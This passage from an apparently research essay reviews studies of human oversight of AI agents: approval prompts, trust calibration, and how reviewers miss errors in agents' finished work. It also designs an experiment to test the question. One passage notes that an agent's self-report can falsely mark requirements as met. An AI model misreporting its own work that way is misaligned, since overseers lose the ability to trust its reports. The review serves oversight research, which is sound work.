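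These students estimated that the aid's instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. By the definitions used earlier, they trusted the aid too little on average but still relied on it when it was wrong. They also had to keep a moving target centred on the screen throughout, which left less attention for checking the instruments. Likewise, an approval prompt that makes a user more doubtful may have little effect on the errors she accepts if she is too busy to investigate.

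### Feeling responsible for the answer

Approval could also lead people to check results better if it makes them feel accountable. A user who knows her name will appear beside an analysis may want to be sure it is right. The evidence for this comes from other automated systems and is mixed.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors overall, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable, who seem to have been better at resisting bad advice.

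The results for professional pilots are weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that students and pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more often and made fewer errors. But they also report that, in the study of pilots, trying to make some of them more accountable had no significant effect on performance. The benefit appeared only when a later analysis compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

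Feeling accountable may not have caused the difference, because a conscientious pilot might both feel more accountable and check the instruments more often, regardless of instructions. Professional pilots may also have already felt so responsible that an extra instruction added little, whereas students in a laboratory had less reason to care.

The pilots who made fewer errors felt accountable for their own performance, and approving an agent's action may not create this kind of accountability. A person who clicks "allow" may feel responsible if the script deletes a database but not if it computes a wrong average. She may feel less responsible for the answer than if she had written the analysis herself, because the agent did the work and she only allowed the script to run.

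Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often leads people to work harder and make better decisions, but that anticipating someone else's preferences can make their decisions worse. If the head of the hospital department hopes to announce that the new drug works, the researcher who has to present the analysis might recheck the p-value of 0.008 because she will have to defend it, or she might leave it alone because it is the answer her boss wants.

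## What happened when approval was compared with automatic execution

Approving an agent's actions could plausibly raise or lower trust in the result, so answering the question requires an experiment in which some people approve the actions and others let the agent act alone. The closest to this is *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2025), which found no evidence that taking part in a run changed how well people's trust matched the result. But its participants did much more than approve actions, and its main measure of trust could have missed a rise in overtrust.

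### Six errands with an agent

The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced mostly poor plans. Each person supervised an agent on six simulated errands, in random order: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as buying 10,000 euros.

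The experiment varied two things, which gave four groups:

| | Agent acted automatically | User took part in each action |
|---|---:|---:|
| User could not change the plan | 63 people | 64 people |
| User could edit the plan | 61 people | 60 people |

People allowed to edit the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Splitting mattered because the agent performed only one action for each main step. Its currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars under the same step, so unless someone split that step, the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

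People who took part in the run saw each proposed action before it happened and had three buttons. "Proceed" allowed the action. "Feedback" let them comment, and the agent then proposed an action again. "Specify Action" let them pick an action from a list and fill in the details themselves. After an action ran, they saw its result and could move on or tell the agent to try again.

At the planning stage of each errand, the researchers asked people whether they trusted that executing the plan could give a correct outcome, yes or no. At the execution stage, they asked the same question about the execution. After all six errands, people filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the assistant.

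To score the yes-or-no answers, the researchers compared them with the quality of the plan, which they rated from 1 to 5, and with the correctness of the result:

*calibrated trust in the plan = I(trusted, plan rated 5) + I(distrusted, plan rated below 5)*

*calibrated trust in the execution = I(trusted, result correct) + I(distrusted, result wrong)*

Here I equals 1 if everything in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a group's average score is the share of its answers that matched the facts.

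### What taking part changed

Neither editing the plan nor taking part in the run significantly affected scores on the general trust questionnaire. Calibrated trust in the execution also barely changed. Among people whose plans were fixed, it averaged 0.66 when the agent acted automatically and 0.65 when they took part. Among people who could edit the plan, it averaged 0.64 and 0.65 respectively, but the researchers left out the errands on which editing had made the plan worse. That could have removed the less careful editors' results, so the comparison between the groups with fixed plans is more reliable.

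People who took part in the execution were significantly less confident about it than people whose agent did everything. This is the opposite of what we would expect if approval simply reassured people. But the researchers describe this as lower confidence in people's own decisions, so participants may have doubted their own choices rather than the agent's work.

User involvement did improve the results of one task, planning a trip to Japan. The agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. With a fixed plan, 6 per cent of automatic runs ended correctly, but 23 per cent did when the user could step in. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise cite three systems in which people and agents together outperformed agents alone. Even so, about three-quarters of the people who could have corrected the itinerary ended up with a wrong result.

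Editing plans was less useful. It slightly improved the flawed currency plan and raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But people also made good plans worse by editing them. The alarm plan's rating fell from a perfect 5 to an average of 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the share of correct alarm settings fell from about 92 to 78 per cent across the combined groups.

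People who were involved in both planning and execution reported a heavier workload on a standard questionnaire. Involvement in planning affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while involvement in execution affected effort and how well people thought they had performed.

### Almost everyone trusted the flawed plans

We can also use the published averages to work out how often people trusted bad plans. When a plan was flawed and nobody could edit it, a person scored 1 for calibrated trust only by distrusting it, so one minus the average score is the share of people who trusted it. For the television repair, the fully automatic group averaged 0.10, so 90 per cent trusted a flawed plan.

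The same calculation works for the other flawed plans, and for a good plan the score is itself the share who trusted it. This table covers the two groups with fixed plans:

| Errand | Plan | Trusted plan, automatic run | Trusted plan, user took part | Correct result, automatic run | Correct result, user took part |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Currency | Flawed | 89% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 79% | 89% | 78% | 72% |
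| TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 97% | 44% | 42% |
| Alarms | Good | 94% | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Flights | Good | 87% | 84% | 98% | 91% |
| Trip | Good | 81% | 81% | 6% | 23% |

On the television repair, people answered the question about the plan at the planning stage, before they had approved any actions on that errand. The difference between 90 and 97 per cent therefore should not be read as an effect of approving actions. The two groups had seen the same plan and differed only in their instructions and their experience on earlier errands.

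Across both groups, people trusted flawed plans and good plans equally often, 87 per cent of the time, so their answers gave essentially no information about which plans were good. This also explains why calibrated trust in the plan averaged about 0.50 in every group. Half the plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would be right half the time.

It is harder to tell how much of this was overtrust, because the researchers asked people whether the plan could give a correct outcome but scored their answers against the plan's quality. A plan's quality often didn't match its outcome. The credit-card plan left out a step for finding the full card number, yet the researchers scored 78 per cent of its automatic runs as correct. They counted people who trusted that plan as miscalibrated, even though it usually worked. The trip plan was good but nearly always led to a wrong result, and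 they counted the 81 per cent who trusted it as calibrated. Across the whole experiment, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended with a wrong result.

A yes also doesn't show how sure someone was. If everyone in a group gave the television plan a 60 per cent chance of working, they might all reasonably say yes. The clearest case of misplaced trust is the currency plan, which between 80 and 89 per cent of people trusted even though it never worked as written.

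### Trust in results that were wrong

The currency errand also gives the most direct comparison between approving an agent's actions and letting it act alone. When people could not edit the plan, every result was wrong, whether or not they took part in the run, so the share who trusted a wrong result is one minus calibrated trust in the execution. That share was 52 per cent (33 of 63 people) in the automatic group and 56 per cent (36 of 64) among those who took part.

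The difference of 4 percentage points is in the direction critics of approval prompts would expect, but it is far too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 points lower to 21 points higher. Approval prompts could have made people noticeably more or less willing to trust a wrong result, and the experiment would probably not have detected either effect.

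In both groups, trust after the run was much lower than trust in the plan had been. In the automatic group, it fell from 89 to 52 per cent. Many people in that group evidently noticed that something had gone wrong, even though they were never asked to approve an action.

This calculation can't be done for both groups on any other errand, because on the others some results were right and some were wrong. On the television repair, calibrated trust was 0.51 in the automatic group and 0.41 among people who took part. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the people who took part could have trusted more wrong results or distrusted more right ones.

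### How calibrated trust can hide a change

Calibrated trust in the execution can also be calculated for a whole group. If *p* is the share of results that are right, *R* is the share of right results that people trust, and *W* is the share of wrong results that people trust, then

*calibrated trust = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W).*

Suppose half the results are right. Without prompts, people trust 70 per cent of the right results and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives

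0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65.

Now suppose that approving the run makes them readier to believe whatever comes out of it. They trust 80 per cent of the right results and 50 per cent of the wrong ones:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Overtrust in wrong results has risen by a quarter, and calibrated trust hasn't changed. Averages of 0.66 in one group and 0.65 in another are therefore consistent with no effect on anyone, but also with a general increase in trust, which several of the proposed explanations would produce.

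The same thing could have happened in the real data, for example with the trip to Japan. Calibrated trust was almost identical in the two groups with fixed plans, at 0.37 when the agent acted automatically and 0.38 when people took part. But 6 per cent of the automatic group's results were correct, compared with 23 per cent of the other group's. If both groups trusted nine in ten of their correct results, the automatic group would have trusted 66 per cent of its wrong results and the other group 78 per cent.

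That assumption is a guess. Depending on how people treated correct results, the figure for those who took part could be anywhere from 51 to 81 per cent, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for the automatic group. Even a real increase would not prove that approving actions had made anyone more trusting. The people who noticed the bad itinerary and replaced it no longer had a wrong result to judge, so those left with one were disproportionately people who hadn't noticed. They would have been more trusting in either group.

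### Why this was not a test of a yes-or-no prompt

An ordinary approval prompt lets a person allow or stop an action. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could also redirect the agent, and 114 of the 124 who took part in the run changed or commented on at least one action. Over 744 errands, they specified their own action 445 times and gave feedback 254 times, or nearly one intervention per errand.

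Choosing or correcting an agent's actions could affect trust in ways that a bare approval prompt would not. A user who chose the itinerary herself is partly judging her own work when she says whether she trusts the result. Correcting one action gives a user good reason to trust the result more, but having to correct three may make her trust it less. All these users are in the same group, so their reactions could have cancelled out.

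Participants also saw each action's output before moving to the next step, and could repeat the action if they weren't satisfied. They were therefore approving each action and then checking its output, two judgments we need to separate. In Claude Code's manual mode, by contrast, a user can allow a script without looking at its output.

Participants also didn't all judge the same results, because the agent's behaviour varied from run to run, even within the automatic group, and people who intervened changed it further. Finally, participants said whether they trusted a result but never had to use it. They earned a bonus of 5 pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, so they had a reason to get the errand right but no particular reason to report their trust accurately.

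The experiment shows that involving people more deeply in an agent's work doesn't reliably make their trust more accurate. We can't tell from it whether clicking "allow" makes people more likely to believe a wrong result.

### Later experiments

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying only approval in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three versions of an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. In the first, people had to approve or edit every message before the agent sent it. In the second, they decided only on messages that another model had flagged as possibly revealing something private. In the third, the agent sent everything automatically, and people could only watch.

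Reported trust did not differ significantly between people who approved every message and people who approved none. People who saw only the flagged messages trusted the agent more and felt more in control than those who approved every message, even though they had fewer chances to intervene.

Before the chat, participants had given the agent real personal information and marked which parts the others must not learn. Every agent that could use all of this information produced at least one message containing something its user had marked as sensitive. Afterwards, 62 per cent of the people who had approved every message recognised that the agent's messages contained such information, compared with 68 per cent in the group with flagged messages and 58 per cent in the automatic group.

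These percentages come from only about 50 people in each group, so the gap between approving everything and approving nothing is two people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap runs from about 15 points worse to 23 points better. The percentages also count only real leaks, so someone who suspected every message would have scored perfectly. As with the errands, people could edit as well as approve.

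Still, this should have been an easy case for approval. A message is both the action and the finished work, so anyone who reads it at the prompt sees everything there is to check. Participants also knew their own secrets better than any reviewer knows a dataset. Yet nearly four in ten of those who had approved or edited every message did not recognise the leak. A prompt for a script shows much less of what a reviewer needs to check, so we shouldn't expect it to make people better at judging the script's output.

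Other experiments have varied when people step in but haven't measured whether they accept wrong results. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised a scripted agent that made mistakes copied from real agents' failures. For each kind of task, they checked its work at intervals in one trial and only at the end in another. Checking at intervals cut the average time to finish a task correctly from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Most of the time saved came from early errors, because people could fix them before the agent built on them.

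At each stop, the person had to say whether the work so far was correct, so the experiment tested repeated validation rather than permission to continue. Its design is still a useful model. A script kept the agent's accuracy and speed the same for everyone, and the researchers put the error in the same place in both trials of a task. They also gave each person one trial without an error so that people would not assume there was always one.

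Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising an agent on the live web with 48 people. The strategy more clearly affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they saw. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did not help people intervene as much. Differences in trust depended on the context, and no strategy was best on every measure. These results concern actions during the run, so they do not show whether approval affected people's belief in the finished work.

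At the end of the simulated day in Yan's study, participants reviewed the actions that the assistant had carried out and marked each one as fine, unwanted or uncertain. Yan does not report the answers, and they would not have shown whether approval makes people accept bad results. The eight actions that one group approved and another group's assistant performed automatically were all necessary for the task, so comparing the two groups' ratings could show only whether approval makes people happier with good actions.

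### A direct test

The missing experiment would give everyone the same result to judge and change only what happens beforehand. Researchers could recruit people who analyse data for a living and give each the question about blood-pressure drugs. An agent would appear to work through the task but would actually replay a recording. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three versions.

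In the automatic version, the script runs and the report appears. In the approval version, the agent stops first, shows the command `python3 compare_groups.py readings.csv`, and waits for the person to click "Allow" or "Deny". In the third version, it stops at the same moment but shows only a "Continue" button.

Comparing approval with automatic execution would measure the whole effect of adding a prompt, including any effect of being interrupted or having to click. Using the empty click as the comparison instead would exclude those effects. A larger study could separate the effect of reading from that of consenting by adding a group that reads the command and then clicks "Continue".

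The prompt has to appear before any result, as it would in practice. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for AI-assisted social science that deliberately uses this order. Researchers approve each stage before they see the estimates that depend on it, so they cannot choose a method because they like its answer. The paper has no data on how long the researchers spent at these stages or what they looked at, so it can't show how approving affected their later judgment.

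Dropping people who click "Deny" would leave only the more compliant people in the approval group, and they may also be more likely to accept a wrong result. Yan's participants refused about 6 per cent of harmless requests. At that rate, with five prompts and independent decisions, about 27 per cent of the group (1 − 0.94⁵) would refuse at least once. Keeping everyone in the analysis would be better. After a refusal, the program could show a message that a colleague has allowed the step, followed by the same report that everyone else sees.

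The planted errors should cover the parts of an analysis that a prompt leaves unchecked, and each needs a correct counterpart:

| Part of the analysis | Wrong version | Correct version | Where a reviewer could find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Drops 20 patients who missed a reading | Keeps them | Number of patients in the data and in the results |
| Method | Treats 720 readings as separate people | Uses one average per patient | The script |
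| Interpretation | Says that the new drug lowers blood pressure | Says that the two groups differed | Notes on how doctors chose the drug |

Every command must be safe to run. Otherwise someone might sensibly reject a report because the agent tried something dangerous, which wouldn't show whether approval affects trust in the results. The wrong reports must also look as polished and interesting as the correct ones, so that people can't tell them apart by appearance. Before the main study, the researchers should give the reports to people similar to the participants and tell them to look for mistakes. Researchers can't detect an effect of approval using an error that nobody finds even when told to look, or one that everyone finds at a glance.

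Each participant would accept, correct or reject the report, and separately estimate the chance that it is right. Anyone who corrected or rejected it would also need to say what was wrong, because a person could reject it over a badly labelled chart without noticing the missing patients. Among people who missed an error, the estimates would show whether those who had approved the run were more confident in the report.

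### Error detection and willingness to accept

The number of accepted errors alone would not show whether approval prompts make people worse at spotting errors or more willing to accept everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which describes how to test people's skill at working with AI, cites an experiment in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong.

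Signal detection theory can separate the two possibilities. Alongside *d′*, which here measures error detection, it provides a second score for how willing people are to accept results in general:

*willingness = −½ × [z(share of wrong results rejected) + z(share of right results rejected)].*

It is zero for someone with no leaning either way and rises as they accept more of everything. Suppose people in the automatic group accept 40 per cent of wrong results and 80 per cent of right ones. If approval raises the acceptance of wrong results to 50 per cent, the explanation depends on what happens to the right ones:

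| Group | Wrong results accepted | Right results accepted | Error detection (*d′*) | Willingness to accept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Automatic execution | 40% | 80% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Approval makes people readier to accept | 50% | 86% | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Approval makes people worse at detecting errors | 50% | 72% | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The two kinds of harm would need different remedies. If approval makes people more willing to accept everything, a reminder that nobody has checked the result might be enough. If it makes them worse at finding errors, perhaps because reviewing commands has used up their attention, a reminder won't restore it.

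### How many people the test needs

An increase from 40 to 50 per cent would matter in practice, since one more wrong result in ten would get through. Detecting it takes a large study. If each person judges one wrong result, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².*

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With *p₁* = 0.4 and *p₂* = 0.5,

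*n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

The test needs about 385 people in each of its three groups, or 1,155 people. If each person makes only one decision, the researchers would need another 1,155 to judge correct results, for a total of 2,310. The currency errand had 63 people in one group and 64 in the other. An experiment of that size has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point increase, so not finding one is weak evidence that approval has no effect.

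Smaller effects cost far more. Detecting an increase from 40 to 45 per cent would take about 1,530 people per group for the wrong results alone. Researchers could save on recruits by having each person judge several results, but decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so four decisions from one person are worth less than one decision from each of four people. If the correlation between a person's decisions were 0.2, four wrong results each would reduce the requirement from 385 people to

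385 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 154.

Having each person judge several results has a drawback, because someone who finds one planted error will probably start looking for others. Each person's first judgment is therefore the cleanest measure of approval's effect, and the later ones would show whether any effect lasts once people know that the agent makes mistakes.

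## How well people find errors in an agent's finished work

The sample size for that experiment is based on a guess that people accept 40 per cent of wrong results when the agent runs without asking them anything. Several studies have come close to measuring this by asking people to judge finished work. People often missed errors, even when researchers had warned them to expect some. In one study, a display meant to help reviewers also left them more confident about the errors they missed. But none of these studies compared people who had approved a run with people who had not, so they don't show whether approval prompts affect how many errors people miss.

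### Errors people miss when told to look for them

People who could not have done an analysis themselves depend heavily on the agent's account of it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten such people, marketing and sales professionals who used marketing data at least once a month but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. A language model had written and run the code, and participants read a plain-language account of its methods and results. The researchers edited these accounts where necessary to match the code.

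The researchers found at least one flaw in each of the model's eight answers, without planting any themselves. They also encouraged participants to be suspicious. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and participants had to restate its method in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

Participants still did not find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. Several of the flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. Asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, the model tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most participants missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although they worked in marketing. Asked to maximise sales, the model considered only levels of advertising and other factors that the company had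 already tried, and nobody objected. This flaw is debatable, because the task asked for "reasonable ranges" and a forecast is least reliable outside the range of its data.

One answer chose between two forecasting methods by comparing their mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and actual sales. The better method scored about 134 million. The square root of that, about 11,600, is roughly the typical error in the units of the sales figures. That would be small if weekly sales were in the millions but very large if they were 15,000. The answer did not compare the error with the size of weekly sales, so readers couldn't tell whether the forecasts were any good. One marketing associate still thought that comparing two models "seemed to be a productive idea", but a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

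In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave 18 people new answers to the same tasks, with the method split into separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing answer in this form noticed that the model had tested only one price. Another nine saw the same steps with two alternative methods listed under each, and four of them noticed. But on four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. With nine people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

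We can't calculate an overreliance rate from these surveys, because participants listed shortcomings but did not decide whether to use the analysis. Every analysis also had a flaw, so we don't know how often the same people would have criticised a sound one. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't make people better at catching the rest.

### What makes an analyst suspicious

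Professional data analysts have more ways to check. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 analysts at a large software company in 2023. The analysts reviewed answers from Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran its own code. They could read its explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original data, the intermediate tables and the result. They completed 52 reviews, 39 of which involved a wrong answer.

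In 41 of the 52 reviews, the analyst began with the procedure, trying to work out what the AI had done. Many turned to the data only after something seemed wrong. Analysts noticed a possible problem and kept investigating 31 times. In 17 of those cases they then examined the data, and in 13 of the 17 they had been focusing on the procedure until then.

The analysts usually became suspicious when something clashed with what they already knew. One saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Another thought 2,800 flights in a day sounded like too many, and the AI had counted rows of booking data instead of flights. In a task about the top-rated Nivea products, analysts browsing the data found a separate brand called "Nivea Men", which the AI had left out.

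Analysts also tended to notice errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it assumed a column labelled "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The assumption was wrong, but people could question it because the AI had written it down.

The hospital researcher would have had neither kind of clue, because a difference of 4 mmHg between two blood-pressure drugs is believable and the agent did not mention that it had dropped anyone from the data. If analysts examine the data mainly after something looks odd, they are least likely to examine it when a wrong answer looks normal.

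Gu and colleagues describe how analysts check for errors but do not report what share of the errors the analysts found. The analysts were also working with unfamiliar data and knew that they were looking for mistakes. In their own work, they might know the data better but check less carefully.

### How a reasonable process misleads

Agents often show reviewers a trace, a record of the steps the agent took. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web to answer questions and complete tasks.

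In the earliest study, people worked alongside the agent. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's own website and said that this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

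Those ten failures reflect the work of both the person and the agent, and people were supervising three tasks at once. On the easiest task, adding a pizza to an online order, eight of nine completed attempts succeeded. The aquarium result shows that plan editing and action approval did not prevent wrong answers, but the study can't show that these controls caused any because it had no group without them.

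In the next study, people did not supervise the agent and only judged its finished answers. The researchers made three summaries of the agent's work by hand: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer. People could also open the full trace at any time.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
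|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 s |
| Text with evidence | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 s |

People did best with the list of requirements and assumptions, but the comparison is unreliable. Each summary came with its own three questions, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find. The list's lead of 26 percentage points over the flowchart is also very uncertain. Even if each judgement had come from a different person, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 points in the flowchart's favour to 54 points in the list's.

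Six of the 12 people explained at least one wrong judgement by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar.

One question in the last of the three studies, for example, asked which members of Apple's board of directors had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined the board. The agent named only Susan Wagner and missed Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar.

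Suppose a reviewer reads that the agent found a list of directors, looked up their careers and compared their jobs with the dates they joined. She would have done the same, so she is satisfied with the method. She then opens the page about Wagner and finds that it supports the answer. But the mistake concerns two people whom the agent left out. Nothing in the answer draws her attention to them, and checking Wagner's career again would not reveal the mistake.

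A reasonable process is weak evidence because wrong answers usually have one too. Suppose 80 per cent of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable for 95 per cent of the right answers and 85 per cent of the wrong ones. When the process looks reasonable, the chance that the answer is right is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.82.

Several minutes of reading should make the reviewer only 2 percentage points more confident that the answer is right. Suppose she looks up the directors the agent left out, and that every right answer would pass this check but only 30 per cent of wrong ones would. An answer that passes has a 93 per cent chance of being right.

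Reviewers can also miss errors in the agent's sources and assumptions. In the aquarium example, the arithmetic could be correct even if one of the ticket prices was a guess. A reviewer who repeated the multiplication would get the agent's answer and feel reassured. In the study of analysts, one person used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then accepted the result because it matched. The AI had counted the units that customers returned, but the question was about the number of different products. The match was weak evidence that the result was right, because the analyst's expectation came partly from the AI's own account.

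Participants also used the process to find errors, so hiding it would not solve this. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the people recommending a hike had children, although the question required it. Some found the list of requirements confusing because it was so detached from what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the list and four times when using the flowchart.

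### More confident, but no better at finding errors

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the trace. A tick, question mark or cross beside each requirement showed whether the agent had met it, and clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They saw four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, and had about five minutes per answer.

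The researchers prepared the display by hand but followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. A working product could easily show false ticks for the same reason.

Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary trace and 77 per cent with the new display. The published averages also let us work out how many judgements of each kind people made:

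| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People accepted 46 per cent of the wrong answers with either display. The whole improvement in accuracy came from people accepting two right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. The researchers estimated the effect on accuracy at 0.18 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the display might have improved accuracy considerably or reduced it somewhat.

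Confidence changed more. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average rating rose by 0.85 standard deviations, from between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to nearly "quite" confident. The interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The estimate comes from 11 judgements with each display and is one of several comparisons the researchers made. Across all judgements, right and wrong, the estimated rise was 0.56 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.19 to 2.51.

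With the ordinary trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a low confidence rating was a reason to check an answer again. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both, so if the result holds, the display removed a useful warning.

Participants in this study did not approve any of the agent's actions. Their extra confidence came from how the researchers presented the finished work, possibly from the rows of green ticks. An approval prompt might have a similar effect, but the study gives no evidence that it does.

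When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they did so faster with the display, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace, though the interval for that difference also includes zero.

### Checks that could not reveal the error

In a more recent experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) followed people's checks step by step to see where those checks failed. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent that edited the file directly, without an approval prompt. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

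Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The failures were rarely due to not checking at all. The researchers traced how far people got in each task:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---:|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked for a problem specific to the task | 40 |
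| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed another two errors without going through all these stages, bringing the total fixed to 28. The biggest drop-off came early, when people in 23 tasks did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this error. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose it, because the code handled cancellations correctly. Testing a $100 charge followed by a $100 refund would, because the balance should be zero and the program would give $100. Choosing that test requires thinking about how refunds could go wrong.

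In five tasks, people ran the right test and its output showed the error, but they did not recognise what the output meant.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. More time probably helped, but fixing an error also takes time, so the difference exaggerates the benefit of checking for longer. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest.

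Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of the hidden errors, up from 28 per cent. They targeted their checks better and understood the results better in the second half, but didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, even though many had just learned that they had missed something.

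People also seemed to be more careful after seeing the agent fail, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task in which the supplied tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since only six people were in the second situation. If the effect is real, people reviewing a reliable agent may miss many of its errors, because most will follow a run of correct work.

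The researchers chose errors that the supplied tests would miss, and the share that people fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. The 39 per cent figure is therefore not a general rate for finding errors in code.

### When reviewers see only the output

Some reviewers see only the finished product. In *The Observability Gap* (2026), one person judged 3D scenes that a coding agent had built, and gave feedback on how they looked without seeing the code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, that the agent never completed a full task under these conditions. It made steady progress only when the feedback included information from the code.

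Many different faults can produce the same visible problem. In one case, objects were missing from the scene because the way the code handled the ground made the program run out of time. The reviewer could report the missing objects but could not know that the ground code was the cause. When the agent fixed one problem, another would return.

This example comes from one reviewer working on one kind of task with one family of models, so it can't show how common the problem is. The reviewer also had an easier job than someone reading an analysis usually does, because a missing object is easier to see than a wrong average.

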